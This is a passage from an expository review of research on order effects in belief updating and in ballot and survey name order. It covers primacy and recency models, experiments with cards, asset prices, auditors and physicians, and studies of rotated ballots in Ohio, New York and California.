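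That exception disappears in estimation. Suppose the reviewer starts with an estimate of 0.5 and sees one batch worth 0.8 and another worth 0.6, both better than she expected. If the 0.8 batch comes first, she moves up to 0.65. The 0.6 batch is now below her estimate, so she moves down to 0.62. In the other order, she moves up to 0.55 and then to 0.66. The same good result can therefore raise or lower her estimate of the system, depending on what came before it.

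Something similar can happen in evaluation if people expect a piece of evidence to be worth more than zero. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant by McKenzie and colleagues in which an argument has to reach a minimum acceptable strength. If that minimum is +0.3, an argument worth +0.2 falls short by 0.1 and lowers the listener's belief, even though it supports the claim. A vendor might therefore do worse by adding a weak success to a good demonstration than by leaving it out.

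### A simpler source of recency

The contrast effect is only one possible reason why later items count for more. People may just give too little weight to what they believed before. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes this with a weighted form of Bayes' rule, which we can write in terms of odds:

new odds = (old odds)^*u* × (likelihood ratio)^*v*

If *u* and *v* are both 1, this is the ordinary rule. If *u* is less than 1, the person partly forgets or ignores her earlier belief at every step, so the oldest evidence loses the most weight. With *u* at 0.5 and *v* at 1, items with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 move her from even odds to a probability of 0.33 if the favourable item comes first and 0.67 if it comes last. These are close to the 0.32 and 0.68 in the belief-adjustment example, so an experiment with one item of each kind could hardly distinguish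 between the two theories.

The predictions of the weighted rule and the belief-adjustment model can differ when both items are favourable but one is stronger. With ratios of 4 and 2, the weighted rule gives 0.80 if the stronger item comes first and 0.85 if it comes last. The belief-adjustment model predicts no difference if people are evaluating, but it also predicts recency if they are estimating. The test can therefore distinguish the two only when the experimenter knows whether people are evaluating or estimating.

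Changing *v* has no such effect. Someone who squares every likelihood ratio reacts far too strongly to each item, but the squared ratios have the same product in any order. Overreacting to new evidence is therefore not enough to cause this kind of recency, which comes from neglecting the old belief.

### One judgement at the end

So far the person has updated her belief after every item. When an experimenter asks for a single judgement at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn allow for another process, in which the first item becomes the anchor and the person combines all the others before making one adjustment:

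final belief = value of the first item + weight × (combined value of the other items − reference point)

Suppose the reviewer has no prior opinion and estimates a system's accuracy from four batches, worth 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Both her sensitivities are 0.5, and she combines items by averaging them. If the good batches come first, her anchor is 0.8 and the other three average 0.4. The weight is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, so she ends at 0.64. If the bad batches come first, her anchor is 0.2, the others average 0.6, and she ends at 0.36. The plain average of all four is 0.5. The first batch has 60% of the influence on her final estimate, and each of the others has about 13%.

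This primacy effect depends on her adjusting too little. With sensitivities of 1, the weight doubles to 0.8, leaving the first batch with 20% of the influence and each of the others with 27%. She then ends at 0.48 with the good batches first and 0.52 with the bad ones first, so the primacy effect disappears. The effect also depends on her having no earlier opinion. If she had one, it would presumably be the anchor, and all four batches would be averaged together. Asch's participants who waited for the whole list and reported no change may have averaged the items in a similar way.

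People do not always combine the items in this way when they are free to, because holding several items in mind and weighing them together takes more effort than updating after each one. Pietsch and Messier (2017), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, explain that in the model, people fit their method to the response they have to give, but fall back on updating step by step if that becomes too demanding. They would then show recency even though they state only one judgement. A task's complexity, in the model, depends on how much information each item contains and how unfamiliar the task is, so the same ten pages of accounts could be simple for an auditor but complex for a student.

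Pietsch and Messier suggest that time pressure also matters. A little may make people try harder and combine the evidence properly, while a lot would add to their mental load and push them back to updating their beliefs step by step. These are proposals for future experiments, but they would help explain why studies of accountants have had mixed results.

Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to become less sensitive to new items as evidence accumulates, which works against recency in long series. The reviewer in the earlier example starts at 0.5 and evaluates items of +0.6 and −0.6. If her sensitivity falls from 1 for the first item to 0.3 for the second, she ends at 0.66 with the positive item first and 0.34 with the negative item first, so recency has turned into primacy. Primacy and recency cancel out when her sensitivity to the second item is about 0.63. The example uses two items for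 simplicity, but a drop this large would normally take many.

Together, these parts give the following predictions. "Mixed" means that some items are positive and others negative, and "consistent" means that all point the same way.

| Series and evidence | End-of-sequence response | Step-by-step response |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple, mixed | Primacy | Recency |
| Short and complex, mixed | Recency | Recency |
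| Long, mixed | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |
| Short and simple, consistent | Primacy | No effect |
| Short and complex, consistent | No effect | No effect |
| Long, consistent | Primacy | Primacy |

These rows apply to evaluation. "Pull towards primacy" is weaker than "primacy" because, with mixed evidence, early items count for more only if falling sensitivity outweighs the contrast effect. Consistent evidence produces no contrast effect. In estimation, the predictions for mixed evidence also apply to consistent evidence.

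The model's prediction for the reviewer who reads ten contract summaries and then gives one verdict depends on how hard the summaries are. The first few should count most if she can take in each one at a glance. She will probably update as she goes if each summary means checking an unfamiliar contract clause by clause, and then the last few should count most. Her sensitivity to new items might also drop over ten summaries, and the model doesn't give a general figure for how fast that happens. Unless an experiment fixes the model's many conditions and adjustable sensitivities in advance, the model can fit a wide range of results. Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005) found in *Belief Revision in Accounting* that most accounting studies had examined the relevant variables one at a time, which leaves their combined effects uncertain.

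### Confidence and belief perseverance

Although the contrast effect implies that a strong belief is easy to damage, other research found that strong beliefs are hard to change. People can be reluctant to give up a belief even after its original evidence has been completely discredited, which psychologists call belief perseverance. If people form a belief from the first items and then resist changing it in response to later ones, the result is primacy.

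Early items could outweigh later ones in several ways. The person may reinterpret the later items, as Asch proposed, or discount them because they conflict with her view. She may also want a definite answer and stop revising once she has one. Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues named this desire the need for cognitive closure, and their experiments linked it to stronger primacy effects. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* describes another way, in which the person discards starting probabilities. This can produce primacy but never recency.

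Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that agrees with what one already thinks, does not always produce primacy. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) presents a mathematical model of a person with this bias who hears two opinions in turn. In the model, the later opinion has more influence on the person's final opinion, even if the person hears each one twice in a row. The model produces primacy only when people react to an opinion by moving away from it.

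A listener biased towards the first opinion may resist the second and still move some way towards it, which dilutes the effect of the first. She shows primacy only if her resistance is strong enough to outweigh this dilution. In the earlier example, with items of +0.6 and −0.6, her sensitivity to the second item had to be below about 0.63. At a sensitivity of 0.8, she would still be biased in favour of the first item but would show recency.

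Perseverance and contrast could both be right if they apply to different people or at different times. Morton (1993), in *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments*, proposed that confidence determines which one applies. In this account, someone who is unsure of her belief reacts strongly to contradiction and shows recency. As she becomes more confident, the contrast effect weakens and perseverance grows, until the early evidence counts for more. Morton added this to the belief-adjustment model and tested it on 50 auditing students and 85 experienced auditors from two large firms.

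The participants judged how likely it was that a company's internal controls would prevent or detect serious errors in its accounts. They read equal amounts of information about strengths and weaknesses, with either all the strengths or all the weaknesses first. Morton varied confidence by using people with different amounts of experience and giving half of each group a longer series. Morton then used measured confidence to predict how the order effects would differ between groups.

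The predictions held for the students but not for the auditors. When experienced auditors showed an order effect, it was recency, although one might expect years of practice to make them more confident and more stubborn. Morton suggests that experience may instead make people less prone to perseverance. Confidence may therefore determine the direction of the effect only for people who are new to a task, and confident experts may still give more weight to what they read last.

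### How practice can remove recency

Wang and colleagues also thought confidence was the missing factor, but they expected it to remove order effects rather than reverse them. They objected that the belief-adjustment model treats *α* and *β* as unexplained differences between people. In their view, people should be easy to sway at first, but as they see more cases, their beliefs should become steadier and match how often things actually happen.

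They tested this on 140 students who played the commander of a naval ship and had to decide whether approaching aircraft were friendly. The two clues were whether the aircraft was on a commercial route and whether it gave a friendly response to a warning. The students rated the chance that it was friendly, from 0 to 100, before any clue and after each one. They did this in five sets of test trials, with 36 practice trials between each set and the next. After each practice trial they could find out what the aircraft really was.

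Before practice, the students showed a recency effect. Their final ratings averaged 41.9 when a friendly clue came before a hostile one and 50.8 when the order was reversed. The gap was still visible after the first round of practice but had disappeared by the third. The students also learned how common friendly aircraft were. Where friendly aircraft outnumbered hostile ones three to one, the average rating before any clue rose from 56.7 after the first round to 68.6 after the fourth. In two of the three groups, ratings also changed significantly less from clue to clue as practice went on.

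To explain this, the researchers used UEcho, a computer model that extends Echo, Paul Thagard's network model of how people judge explanations. Each hypothesis and each piece of evidence is a node in the network. Nodes strengthen those they fit with and weaken those they conflict with, until the network settles on the most coherent set of beliefs. UEcho adds confidence to Echo through three changes that come with experience: the activity of its nodes fades more slowly, its sensitivities *α* and *β* fall, and its hypotheses build up support from past cases that does not depend on the current clues.

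UEcho, trained on the same cases, also showed recency that faded with practice. In the group with equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, its gap between the two orders fell from 8.4 points after one round to 0.8 after four. UEcho's order effect ran in the same direction as the students', but before training it was about six times as large. UEcho ended at 23.3 in one order and 76.7 in the other, a gap of 53 points, while the students' gap was 9. Wang and colleagues describe the match with people as remarkably close.

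The belief-adjustment model can also explain the fading without a network. In that model the gap is *αβnp*, so it shrinks quickly if practice lowers both sensitivities. UEcho adds a reason for them to fall. It may also explain why confidence had a different effect here from the one Morton proposed. Practice over many aircraft makes a person less sensitive to both the first and second clues, so recency shrinks towards zero without reversing. If confidence instead grows within a single case, the person becomes less sensitive to the second item than to the first, and primacy can result. UEcho has so far modelled only recency, so it has not been tested on this kind of primacy.

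Wang and colleagues go further and argue that both the recency effect and its disappearance are rational. Beginners do not know which clues matter, so they have to take each one seriously until they gain experience. This justifies reacting strongly to every clue, but it does not explain why the second should count for more than the first, since a beginner could overreact to both and still reach the same answer in either order. Wang and colleagues do mention that the situation might be changing, which would justify favouring the latest clue, but the aircraft in their task did not change sides between clues.

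## What experiments on belief revision found

The belief-adjustment model predicts recency when people evaluate conflicting evidence, and no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. Richard Tubbs and three colleagues tested both predictions in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*. As the model predicts, people gave more weight to the later of two conflicting items. They did so even after being taught how the task worked and how to assess each item.

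But order also mattered when the items agreed. When Tubbs and his colleagues compared judgements made by the same person, the size of the order effect depended mainly on how far apart the two items were in value, whether or not they conflicted. They noted that this went against earlier research and theory.

The weighted form of Bayes' rule, in which people give too little weight to what they believed before, does predict this result. Let *L* be the logarithm of an item's likelihood ratio, so that combining items means adding instead of multiplying. Someone who starts at even odds and reads item 1 and then item 2 ends with log odds of *v*(*uL*₁ + *L*₂). In the other order she ends with *v*(*uL*₂ + *L*₁). The gap between the two is:

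difference in log odds = *v*(1 − *u*)(*L*₂ − *L*₁)

With *u* and *v* fixed, the order effect on the odds depends only on the distance between the items. A conflicting pair with ratios of 4 and 1/4 differs by a factor of 16, as does an agreeing pair with ratios of 32 and 2. If *u* is 0.5 and *v* is 1, the final odds for both pairs are four times as high in one order as in the other. In probabilities, the conflicting pair gives 0.33 and 0.67, while the agreeing pair gives 0.92 and 0.98. An experimenter who measures probabilities could easily miss the second gap.

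That may be why Tubbs had reached a different result three years earlier. For *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, he and two other colleagues ran four experiments with 251 experienced auditors, using detailed audit scenarios. They found no significant order effect when the evidence was all positive or all negative. These results support the model less strongly than they seem to, because a small effect can go undetected. The model can also predict recency with consistent evidence if people are estimating, but Tubbs and his colleagues designed the 1993 tasks as evaluation.

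The other two experiments with auditors used mixed evidence. With two items, the auditors showed recency when they gave a judgement after each item but not when they gave only one at the end. With four items, they showed recency in both cases. This fits the idea that people fall back on updating step by step when there is too much to hold in mind, although almost any result for the single judgement would have been consistent with the model, depending on how complex the scenarios were.

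### One conflicting card

Each participant in Sarnoff's card experiment saw the same cards in several orders, so Sarnoff could tell how many people showed an order effect, which is impossible from an average alone. Sarnoff recruited 60 people online for each of the two main versions and kept 47 and 48 of them respectively, those who made mistakes, such as updating in the wrong direction, in fewer than half of their decisions. In each task, participants drew four cards and gave the probability of each deck after every card. The earlier cards stayed on the screen, so forgetting could not explain an order effect.

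The table shows the average probability that participants gave to the blue deck in the version where 60% of its cards were blue. Sarnoff used a clustering method to sort the participants into two groups by their patterns of answers.

| Cards in order | Bayes' rule | All 47 people | Group of 33 | Group of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, blue, blue | 60% | 63% | 62% | 65% |
| Blue, orange, blue | 60% | 63% | 62% | 63% |
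| Blue, blue, orange | 60% | 54% | 60% | 39% |
| Blue, orange, blue, blue | 69% | 72% | 72% | 71% |
| Blue, blue, orange, blue | 69% | 73% | 75% | 68% |
| Blue, blue, blue, orange | 69% | 62% | 75% | 31% |

On average, people's answers were about 10 points lower when the orange card came last of four, but hardly anyone's answers changed by that amount. The 33 people in the larger group showed no order effect, while the answers of the 14 in the smaller group were 38 points lower. After three blue cards followed by an orange one, those 14 thought the orange deck was more likely. In the version with 80% blue cards, 11 of the 48 people behaved this way, and their answers were 57 points lower when the orange card came last. The smallest gap for such a group was 25 points, after three cards in the 60% version.

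The clustering exaggerates these gaps somewhat, because it used the same answers that define the order effect. Someone who gave one unusually low answer by accident could end up in the smaller group. But people who overreacted to a conflicting third card also tended to overreact to a conflicting fourth card in a different sequence, with a correlation of 0.715. Much of the difference between people therefore seems stable, at least within one session.

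Across the two versions, 25 of 95 people were strongly sensitive to order. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 36%. If a quarter of people dropped by 38 points and everyone else ignored order, a random group of 20 would usually include between two and nine of the sensitive people, so its average order effect could be from 4 to 17 points. Two small experiments could therefore produce different results just because different people signed up.

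Benjamin also notes that in several studies, between a third and a half of participants did not change their belief at all when they received a new signal. A modest average change can therefore be misleading, because it may come from some people who react and others who do not.

Sarnoff's three-card sequences also provide the comparison with the middle position that Benjamin had found missing from earlier experiments. If people had shown primacy, an orange card should have lowered their belief in the blue deck more when it came first than when it came second. Their belief averaged 62.8% when it came first and 62.6% when it came second, so there was no sign of primacy, although there was recency. In the 80% version, the orange card had slightly less influence in first place than in second.

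### When the current belief does not sum up the past

The 14 order-sensitive people corrected themselves quickly. After seeing a blue card, another blue and then an orange, they gave a 39% chance that the cards came from the blue deck. One more blue card raised their estimate to 68%, almost exactly the right answer. Updating from 39% by Bayes' rule would have brought them to only 49%, so they seem to have gone back to the earlier cards instead of starting from their last answer.

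This is a problem for many theories of belief revision. In the weighted form of Bayes' rule, and in the belief-adjustment model with fixed sensitivities, past evidence affects the next judgement only through the person's current belief. Two reviewers who both think an AI system has a 70% chance of being reliable should react the same way to the next summary, even if one has read ten summaries and the other has only heard a colleague's estimate. Sarnoff calls this property prior sufficiency.

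To test it, Sarnoff gave the same participants single-card problems after the sequences. A wheel showed them a starting probability, and they said what they would believe after a blue card and after an orange one. Sarnoff then matched each step in a sequence to that person's single-card problem with the same card colour and the same starting probability, or the closest one available.

Both groups answered differently in the sequence than in the matching single-card problem. When the last of four cards was orange, the larger group ended at 75% in the sequence but 62% in the single-card problem, while the smaller group ended at 31% and 51%. So the larger group, which ignored order, still had a different bias, because the beliefs they built up card by card were too strong compared with those they formed from a given starting point. The smaller group's overreaction largely disappeared when the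 card did not follow a sequence they had watched.

Everyone did the sequences first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. People also had to answer for both colours in the single-card problems, which may have changed how they thought. A second test avoids both difficulties. Sarnoff gave a separate group a starting probability of 60%, which is equivalent to the information from a first blue card. This group then saw the same three cards as people who had answered exactly 60% after drawing the blue card. When the evidence still favoured one deck at the end, those who had drawn the blue card finished 4 to 9 points higher.

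Sarnoff also fitted the weighted form of Bayes' rule to the data, but the fit was poor. After a single blue card, the fitted model underestimated the share of people who gave the most common answer by about 30 percentage points. Adding a separate weight for conflicting cards improved the fit only a little.

The belief-adjustment model allows sensitivity to fall as evidence accumulates, so two people with the same belief could react differently if one had seen more items. This could explain why the larger group reacted less to a conflicting card in a sequence than in a single-card problem. But the same people reacted more to cards that agreed with the earlier ones, which a general fall in sensitivity cannot explain.

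Sarnoff suggests that people look at all the cards together. Two blue cards justify a belief of 69%, and so do three blue cards with one orange. The larger group answered 67% on average in the first case and 74% in the second, as if having more cards in itself made the evidence stronger. When the colours were evenly balanced, most people correctly answered 50%.

By contrast, Benjamin's review tentatively concludes that people update after each batch of evidence. In one experiment he cites, people who saw ten signals one at a time reached different beliefs from people who saw the same signals in twos or fives. Sarnoff's participants could count the cards on the screen again whenever they liked, which may have encouraged them to consider the whole set. A reviewer who keeps no list of her earlier summaries would find it harder to do that.

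### A signal that breaks a streak

The same overreaction and quick recovery appeared in a much larger sample. Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2021), in *Can Agents Add and Subtract When Forming Beliefs?*, recruited 2,061 people for four online experiments and analysed data from 1,482 of them. Participants watched the price of an asset rise or fall six times and judged whether the asset was good or bad. In the main experiment, a good asset had a 70% chance of rising each time and a bad one had a 30% chance. Five of the six price movements went in one direction and one went in the other.

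A rise and a fall were equally strong evidence, so a fall should have exactly cancelled the rise before it. When a streak of rises was interrupted by a fall, the last rise increased people's belief that the asset was good by 3.0 points on average, and the fall then reduced it by 13.7 points. Under Bayes' rule, both changes would have averaged about 7.7 points. People therefore reacted too little to the streak and too much to the fall.

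The next rise reversed most of the overreaction. After accounting for the correct size of each change, the fall had an extra effect of 15.6 points, and the rise recovered 12.1 of them. As in the card experiment, the order effect is large mainly when the conflicting signal is the last thing people see before they decide. A reviewer of this kind might reject a system if she stopped reading right after a serious error, but approve it if she read one more good summary first.

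Kieren and colleagues found that the interruption had to follow at least two signals in the same direction. Beyond that, the length of the streak made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the contrast effect in the belief-adjustment model, since a longer streak should produce a stronger belief and so a larger fall. Suppose every rise is worth +0.3 and every fall −0.3, both sensitivities are 1, and belief starts at 0.5. After two rises, the first fall lowers belief by about 0.12 more than the last rise increased it. After five rises, the excess is about 0.24. Falling sensitivity could cancel this growth, but only if it fell at just the right rate.

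People also adjusted little for the strength of the signals. When the researchers changed the chances from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, each signal became much weaker evidence, yet a fall that interrupted a streak still lowered belief by 13.8 points.

One possible cause of the overreaction is that people expect streaks to continue and are surprised when they end. To test this, the researchers showed 604 people all six price movements in advance, then asked them to judge each stage using only the information available at that point. The overreaction was slightly weaker for falls and about the same for rises, so surprise can explain little of it.

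Kieren and colleagues think that people stop paying attention to signals that confirm what they believe and concentrate on those that don't. In another experiment, people took an average of 9.6 seconds to answer after a confirming signal and 14.5 seconds after a conflicting one. Those who took longest over the conflicting signal also overreacted most. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, because people may need longer to settle on a large change. People in that experiment also had to count how often a particular colour appeared, and the average overreaction was about half its usual size. The extra task may have kept them attentive during the streak.

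These experiments do not show how many participants produced the average effect. The researchers excluded participants whose beliefs were more than 50 points from the correct answer, which may have removed some of those who overreacted most. Sarnoff's results suggest that a minority could account for most of the effect here too.

Kieren and colleagues found a similar pattern in the share prices of 1,456 American companies between 2009 and 2020. Investors reacted more strongly to an earnings surprise when it went against the previous two. This is harder to call a mistake, because a company can change in ways a deck of cards can't. After positive surprises, the difference in prices later narrowed, which suggests that it was at least partly an error. After negative surprises, the difference remained 60 days later.

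### Does expertise protect people?

Order effects occur even among professionals who make judgements from mixed evidence every day. The auditors in Tubbs's experiments showed them, and Morton also found recency among experienced auditors. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts (1990), in *The influence of information presentation order on professional tax judgment*, found that order affected how reasonable tax professionals thought an ambiguous tax treatment was and whether they would recommend it to a client.

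Two years later, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, the same researchers compared professionals with different amounts of experience (Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, 1992). They reported that the order of the evidence influenced only the experienced professionals, while the client's preference influenced only the inexperienced ones. Perhaps the experienced professionals paid more attention to the evidence, so its order affected them more, and the inexperienced ones looked to the client for guidance.

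The physicians in the first section, whose final estimates differed by eight points, give a clearer measure of the size of the order effect. In *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998) sent 400 randomly selected family physicians a short case about urinary tract infection, a common diagnosis in family practice. Usable replies came from 79%, which made the sample larger and more representative than in most studies of experts. The physicians who read the history and examination last gave them more weight (*p* = 0.04).

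The eight-point difference is close to the 9-point gap among Wang's students before practice and the 9 to 15 points among Sarnoff's participants as a whole. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but medical training does not seem to have made the effect much smaller. Physicians may again have differed widely in how much order affected them. If only a quarter were sensitive to order, each of those would have to shift by about 32 points to produce an average of eight. Each physician saw only one order, so the data cannot show how much individuals differed.

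The researchers asked for a probability after each piece of information, the response mode most likely to produce recency. A doctor who reads the whole file before giving a diagnosis may be less affected. On the other hand, the case was short and the task familiar, and real files contain far more information to combine.

Experience in a profession also differs from the repeated practice with quick feedback that removed recency among Wang's students. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three experiments with a very similar task, in which people classified planes as hostile or commercial. They too learned from many examples with feedback, but the order effects remained, so Wang's result is not a general rule about practice.

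Benjamin considers the evidence on training and feedback inconclusive. In one study he cites, undergraduates had 114 hours of lectures, problem-solving and other training in probability. Their final beliefs were on average much closer to Bayes' rule than those of untrained people, but the results do not show whether they were still biased on particular problems. This evidence and the 1993 experiments suggest that a short explanation of the task is unlikely to remove recency, though long practice on one narrow kind of problem might.

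### Where primacy appears

Most of the experiments above found recency, but primacy also occurs in similar tasks. Benjamin lists four studies in which early signals had more influence than middle ones, and one that found no such effect. He suggests that confirmation bias may cause the primacy effect.

In the weighted form of Bayes' rule, primacy appears when *u* is greater than 1, because the person exaggerates her earlier belief at every step. Benjamin found eight studies that had estimated *u*. The estimates ranged from 0.51 (recency) to 1.88 (primacy), with a weighted average of 0.88. The average for *v*, the weight on new evidence, was 0.53. With these averages, someone who reads items with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 ends at a probability of 0.48 or 0.52, depending on the order. The gap is 4 points, compared with 33 in the earlier example, where *u* was 0.5. Sarnoff's results are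 a reason not to treat these weights as a description of how people think, but the weights do suggest that strong recency is not typical of every belief-updating task.

Response mode explains some of the variation, as in Stewart's adjective study and the auditors' experiment with two items. Kieren, Mertes and Weber (2024), in *Information Partitioning, Learning, and Beliefs*, presented the same total information either in small, frequent pieces or in larger, less frequent ones. The smaller pieces made people too sensitive to recent signals and their beliefs less accurate. Giving people more evidence at once therefore seems to reduce recency, but it does not necessarily produce primacy. The auditors who gave a single judgement after two items showed no significant order effect.

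The evidence on length is weaker. The belief-adjustment model predicts that a long series pushes people towards primacy, but the series tested, of four cards or six price movements, were not long. Confidence predicted order effects among Morton's students but not among the experienced auditors.

In Miller and Campbell's mock trial, primacy appeared only when people waited a week before giving their single opinion, so neither response mode nor length can explain it.

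## The order of names on ballots and of answers in surveys

Someone weighing evidence should use every item, but someone choosing from a list needs only one option and can stop at the first acceptable one. For example, a reviewer picking one of ten rival AI systems might try the first, find it good enough and never open the other nine.

Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited time and attention, used the term satisficing for taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best, which can be a sensible way to save effort. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, assume that a voter reads the next name only if the expected benefit is worth the effort. That benefit is tiny because a single vote almost never decides an election. Their model predicts that the top name gains most when there are many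 candidates, when voters know little about them and when the ballot does not show their parties.

Order can also matter to people who read the whole list. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, argue that people usually begin by looking for reasons to choose an option. As they get tired and their short-term memory fills up, they think of fewer reasons for the later names. This normally helps the first candidate. But if a voter can think only of objections, most of them will be to the first candidate. That helps the last candidate, a recency effect that satisficing alone can't produce.

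### Reading a list and hearing one

People tend to favour the early options in a list they read and the late options in a list they hear. A reader can spend as long as she likes on the first option, but a listener hears the second while she is still thinking about the first. The last option is the only one she can think about without being interrupted by another, and it is also the easiest to remember when she answers.

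Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested the effect of order in written lists of answers in 1987 with data from the General Social Survey, a large American survey. Interviewers gave people a card that listed 13 qualities a child might have and asked them to choose the three most important. People chose a quality more often when it was near the top of the card. The effect was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, who probably found the task harder.

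In 2007, Allyson Holbrook, Krosnick and two colleagues analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys, in which respondents heard two options. Most of the order effects favoured the second option, and the effects were larger when the question was hard to understand. Moving a survey from the telephone to a website could therefore reverse the bias, even if the wording stayed the same.

### What rotated ballots show

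Ballots are written lists, so the first name should have the advantage. Most of the 24 studies that Miller and Krosnick reviewed could not test this properly, because they did not compare voters who saw the same names in different orders. Many of them used alphabetical ballots, on which a candidate called Adams might do well because of her position or because people like the name.

Ohio's three largest counties avoided this problem in 1992 by rotating the names from one precinct to the next. Miller and Krosnick found statistically significant order effects in 57 of 118 races there, nearly all in favour of the first name. In two-candidate races with a significant primacy effect, candidates averaged 2.7 percentage points more when listed first than when listed second. The gap was about 5 points in two Franklin County races for the state Supreme Court, where the ballot did not show the candidates'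 parties. For presidential candidates George Bush and Bill Clinton, the difference between being listed first and last was under half a point in every county and not significant.

These figures describe a candidate's share of the vote. In a two-way race, the effect on the margin is twice as large. Suppose being listed first adds one point to a candidate's share. If she gets 50.4% when listed first, she gets 49.4% when listed second, and her opponent's share rises from 49.6% to 50.6%. Her lead of 0.8 points becomes a deficit of 1.2, a change of two points. An effect of 2.7 points would change the margin by 5.4 points.

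Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, studied the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, where party labels could not help voters choose because all the candidates belonged to the same party. The city rotated the names across 5,616 small precincts, so each candidate appeared in every position about equally often. In the four-way contest for governor, each position would have received 25% of the vote if order had no effect, but the first received 27.3%. If about 3% of voters chose the top name because it was first and everyone else ignored the order, that would be enough to produce this result.

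Candidates listed first did better than expected in 71 of the 79 contests. Their advantage over an equal share of the vote was about 2 points in statewide contests and almost 4 points for local party offices. (In a two-way race, this measure is half the gap Miller and Krosnick reported between being listed first and being listed second.) In seven contests, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin. One was a congressional primary that Anthony Weiner won by 1.1 points. He beat Melinda Katz by 3,729 votes to 3,110 on the ballots that listed him first, but lost to her by 3,575 to 3,282 on those that listed her first.

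The research began as evidence for a lawsuit by Koppell's father, who had run for attorney general in that primary. This is a reason for some caution, but the city itself rotated the names, and the pattern appears in nearly every contest.

### Where the advantage disappears

For each election, California officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random and order the candidates' names by the resulting alphabet. In statewide races, they then rotate the names through 80 districts. Ho and Imai analysed 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002 and estimated how much being listed first added to a candidate's share of the vote, compared with all other positions.

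| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 points | 1.9 points |
| Republican | −0.06 points | 2.2 points |
| Libertarian | 0.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Green | 0.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Nonpartisan | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |

Democrats and Republicans gained nothing detectable from being listed first in general elections, where the ballot showed their parties, but gained about two percentage points in primaries. One would expect this if voters use the party label when they have one and position otherwise. In 7 of 59 primaries, the effect may have been larger than the winning margin.

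These results conflict with a well-known claim about the 2000 presidential election. Krosnick and two colleagues had calculated that George W. Bush received 9.5 points more in the Californian districts where he was first than in those where he was last. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* and the Center for Civic Design (2025) still cite this result. But California holds only one draw, and with seven candidates each name was first in only 11 or 12 districts. Ho and Imai found that the share of registered Republicans, which the ballot could not have affected, followed almost the same pattern across positions as Bush's vote. When they compared first place with all the others, Bush's advantage fell to about 1 point and was no longer significant. The original method also implied that being first lowered Al Gore's vote by 4.5 points, which makes little sense as an effect of order.

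California may not represent every state, since *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports an advantage for candidates listed first in general elections as well as primaries. WLRN's *Why are Republicans listed first on Florida's ballots?* (2026) reports Krosnick's view that being listed first could gain Florida's Republicans two to three points in close races. A gain that large is plausible for obscure offices, but the Californian results and the Ohio figures for president give little reason to expect it in a well-known contest where the ballot shows the two candidates' parties. Krosnick has been an expert witness for the people challenging Florida's rule.

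### How often order decides who wins

Ballot order can have an effect larger than the winning margin without changing the result, since the winner may not have been listed first. Meredith and Salant therefore counted winners directly in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (2012), using 7,846 Californian elections for city councils, school boards and community colleges, in which the random alphabet applies without rotation. The first candidate would have won a seat 50.3% of the time by chance but won 55.1% of the time, so being listed first turned about one in ten defeats into a victory.

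*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) reports a similar result from 29,076 local elections between 1995 and 2021. Being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning. The paper draws on the same archive as the earlier study, so it is partly a repeat with more data. Many local contests are close, so a small change in votes can have this much effect on who wins.

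Freeder and colleagues' data also show how a careless comparison can exaggerate the effect. Candidates in first place averaged 33% of the vote and all others 22.9%, a gap of about 10 points. Most of this gap comes from differences in the number of candidates per race, not from voters' behaviour. First-place candidates come disproportionately from small races, where the average share is larger. In a race with two candidates, half are in first place and the average share is 50%, while in a race with ten, only a tenth are in first place and the average share is 10%. The gap shrank to about 1.5 points when they compared races with the same number of candidates.

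The advantage of being listed first was largest for little-known offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member, and it was small and not statistically significant for mayors. Among non-incumbents, it was 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white ones. Freeder and colleagues suggest that being listed first helps most when voters would otherwise overlook a candidate. The results fit this idea but cannot show what voters were thinking.

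The economist Darren Grant also found that ballot order mattered less in better-known races, using data from Texas, where each county draws its ballot order at random. *Being the first name on the ballot has a huge effect* (Mother Jones, 2017) reports that first place added one or two points in the best-known races, three to five in most of the moderately known ones and usually seven to ten in contests for judge. The largest effect, 19.4 points, came from a 2016 Republican primary for the Texas Supreme Court between Paul Green and Rick Green. Even voters who had heard of one of them might have confused him with the other.

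Name order therefore matters most in obscure contests without useful party labels. Ohio has since added party labels to general elections for its Supreme Court, and Winger (2026) reports in *U.S. District Court Upholds Ohio Law Putting Party Labels on General Election* that a federal judge ruled in October 2026 that the state may print them. Miller and Krosnick found some of their largest effects in these races, so the labels should make order matter less there.

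### Is satisficing the whole explanation?

Ho and Imai found that the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates, as satisficing predicts. Meredith and Salant devised a harder test, using elections in which several candidates win seats. If three seats are open, each voter can choose three candidates. A satisficer then has to consider at least the first two names, because she still has votes left after choosing one. The candidates listed first and second should therefore do equally well.

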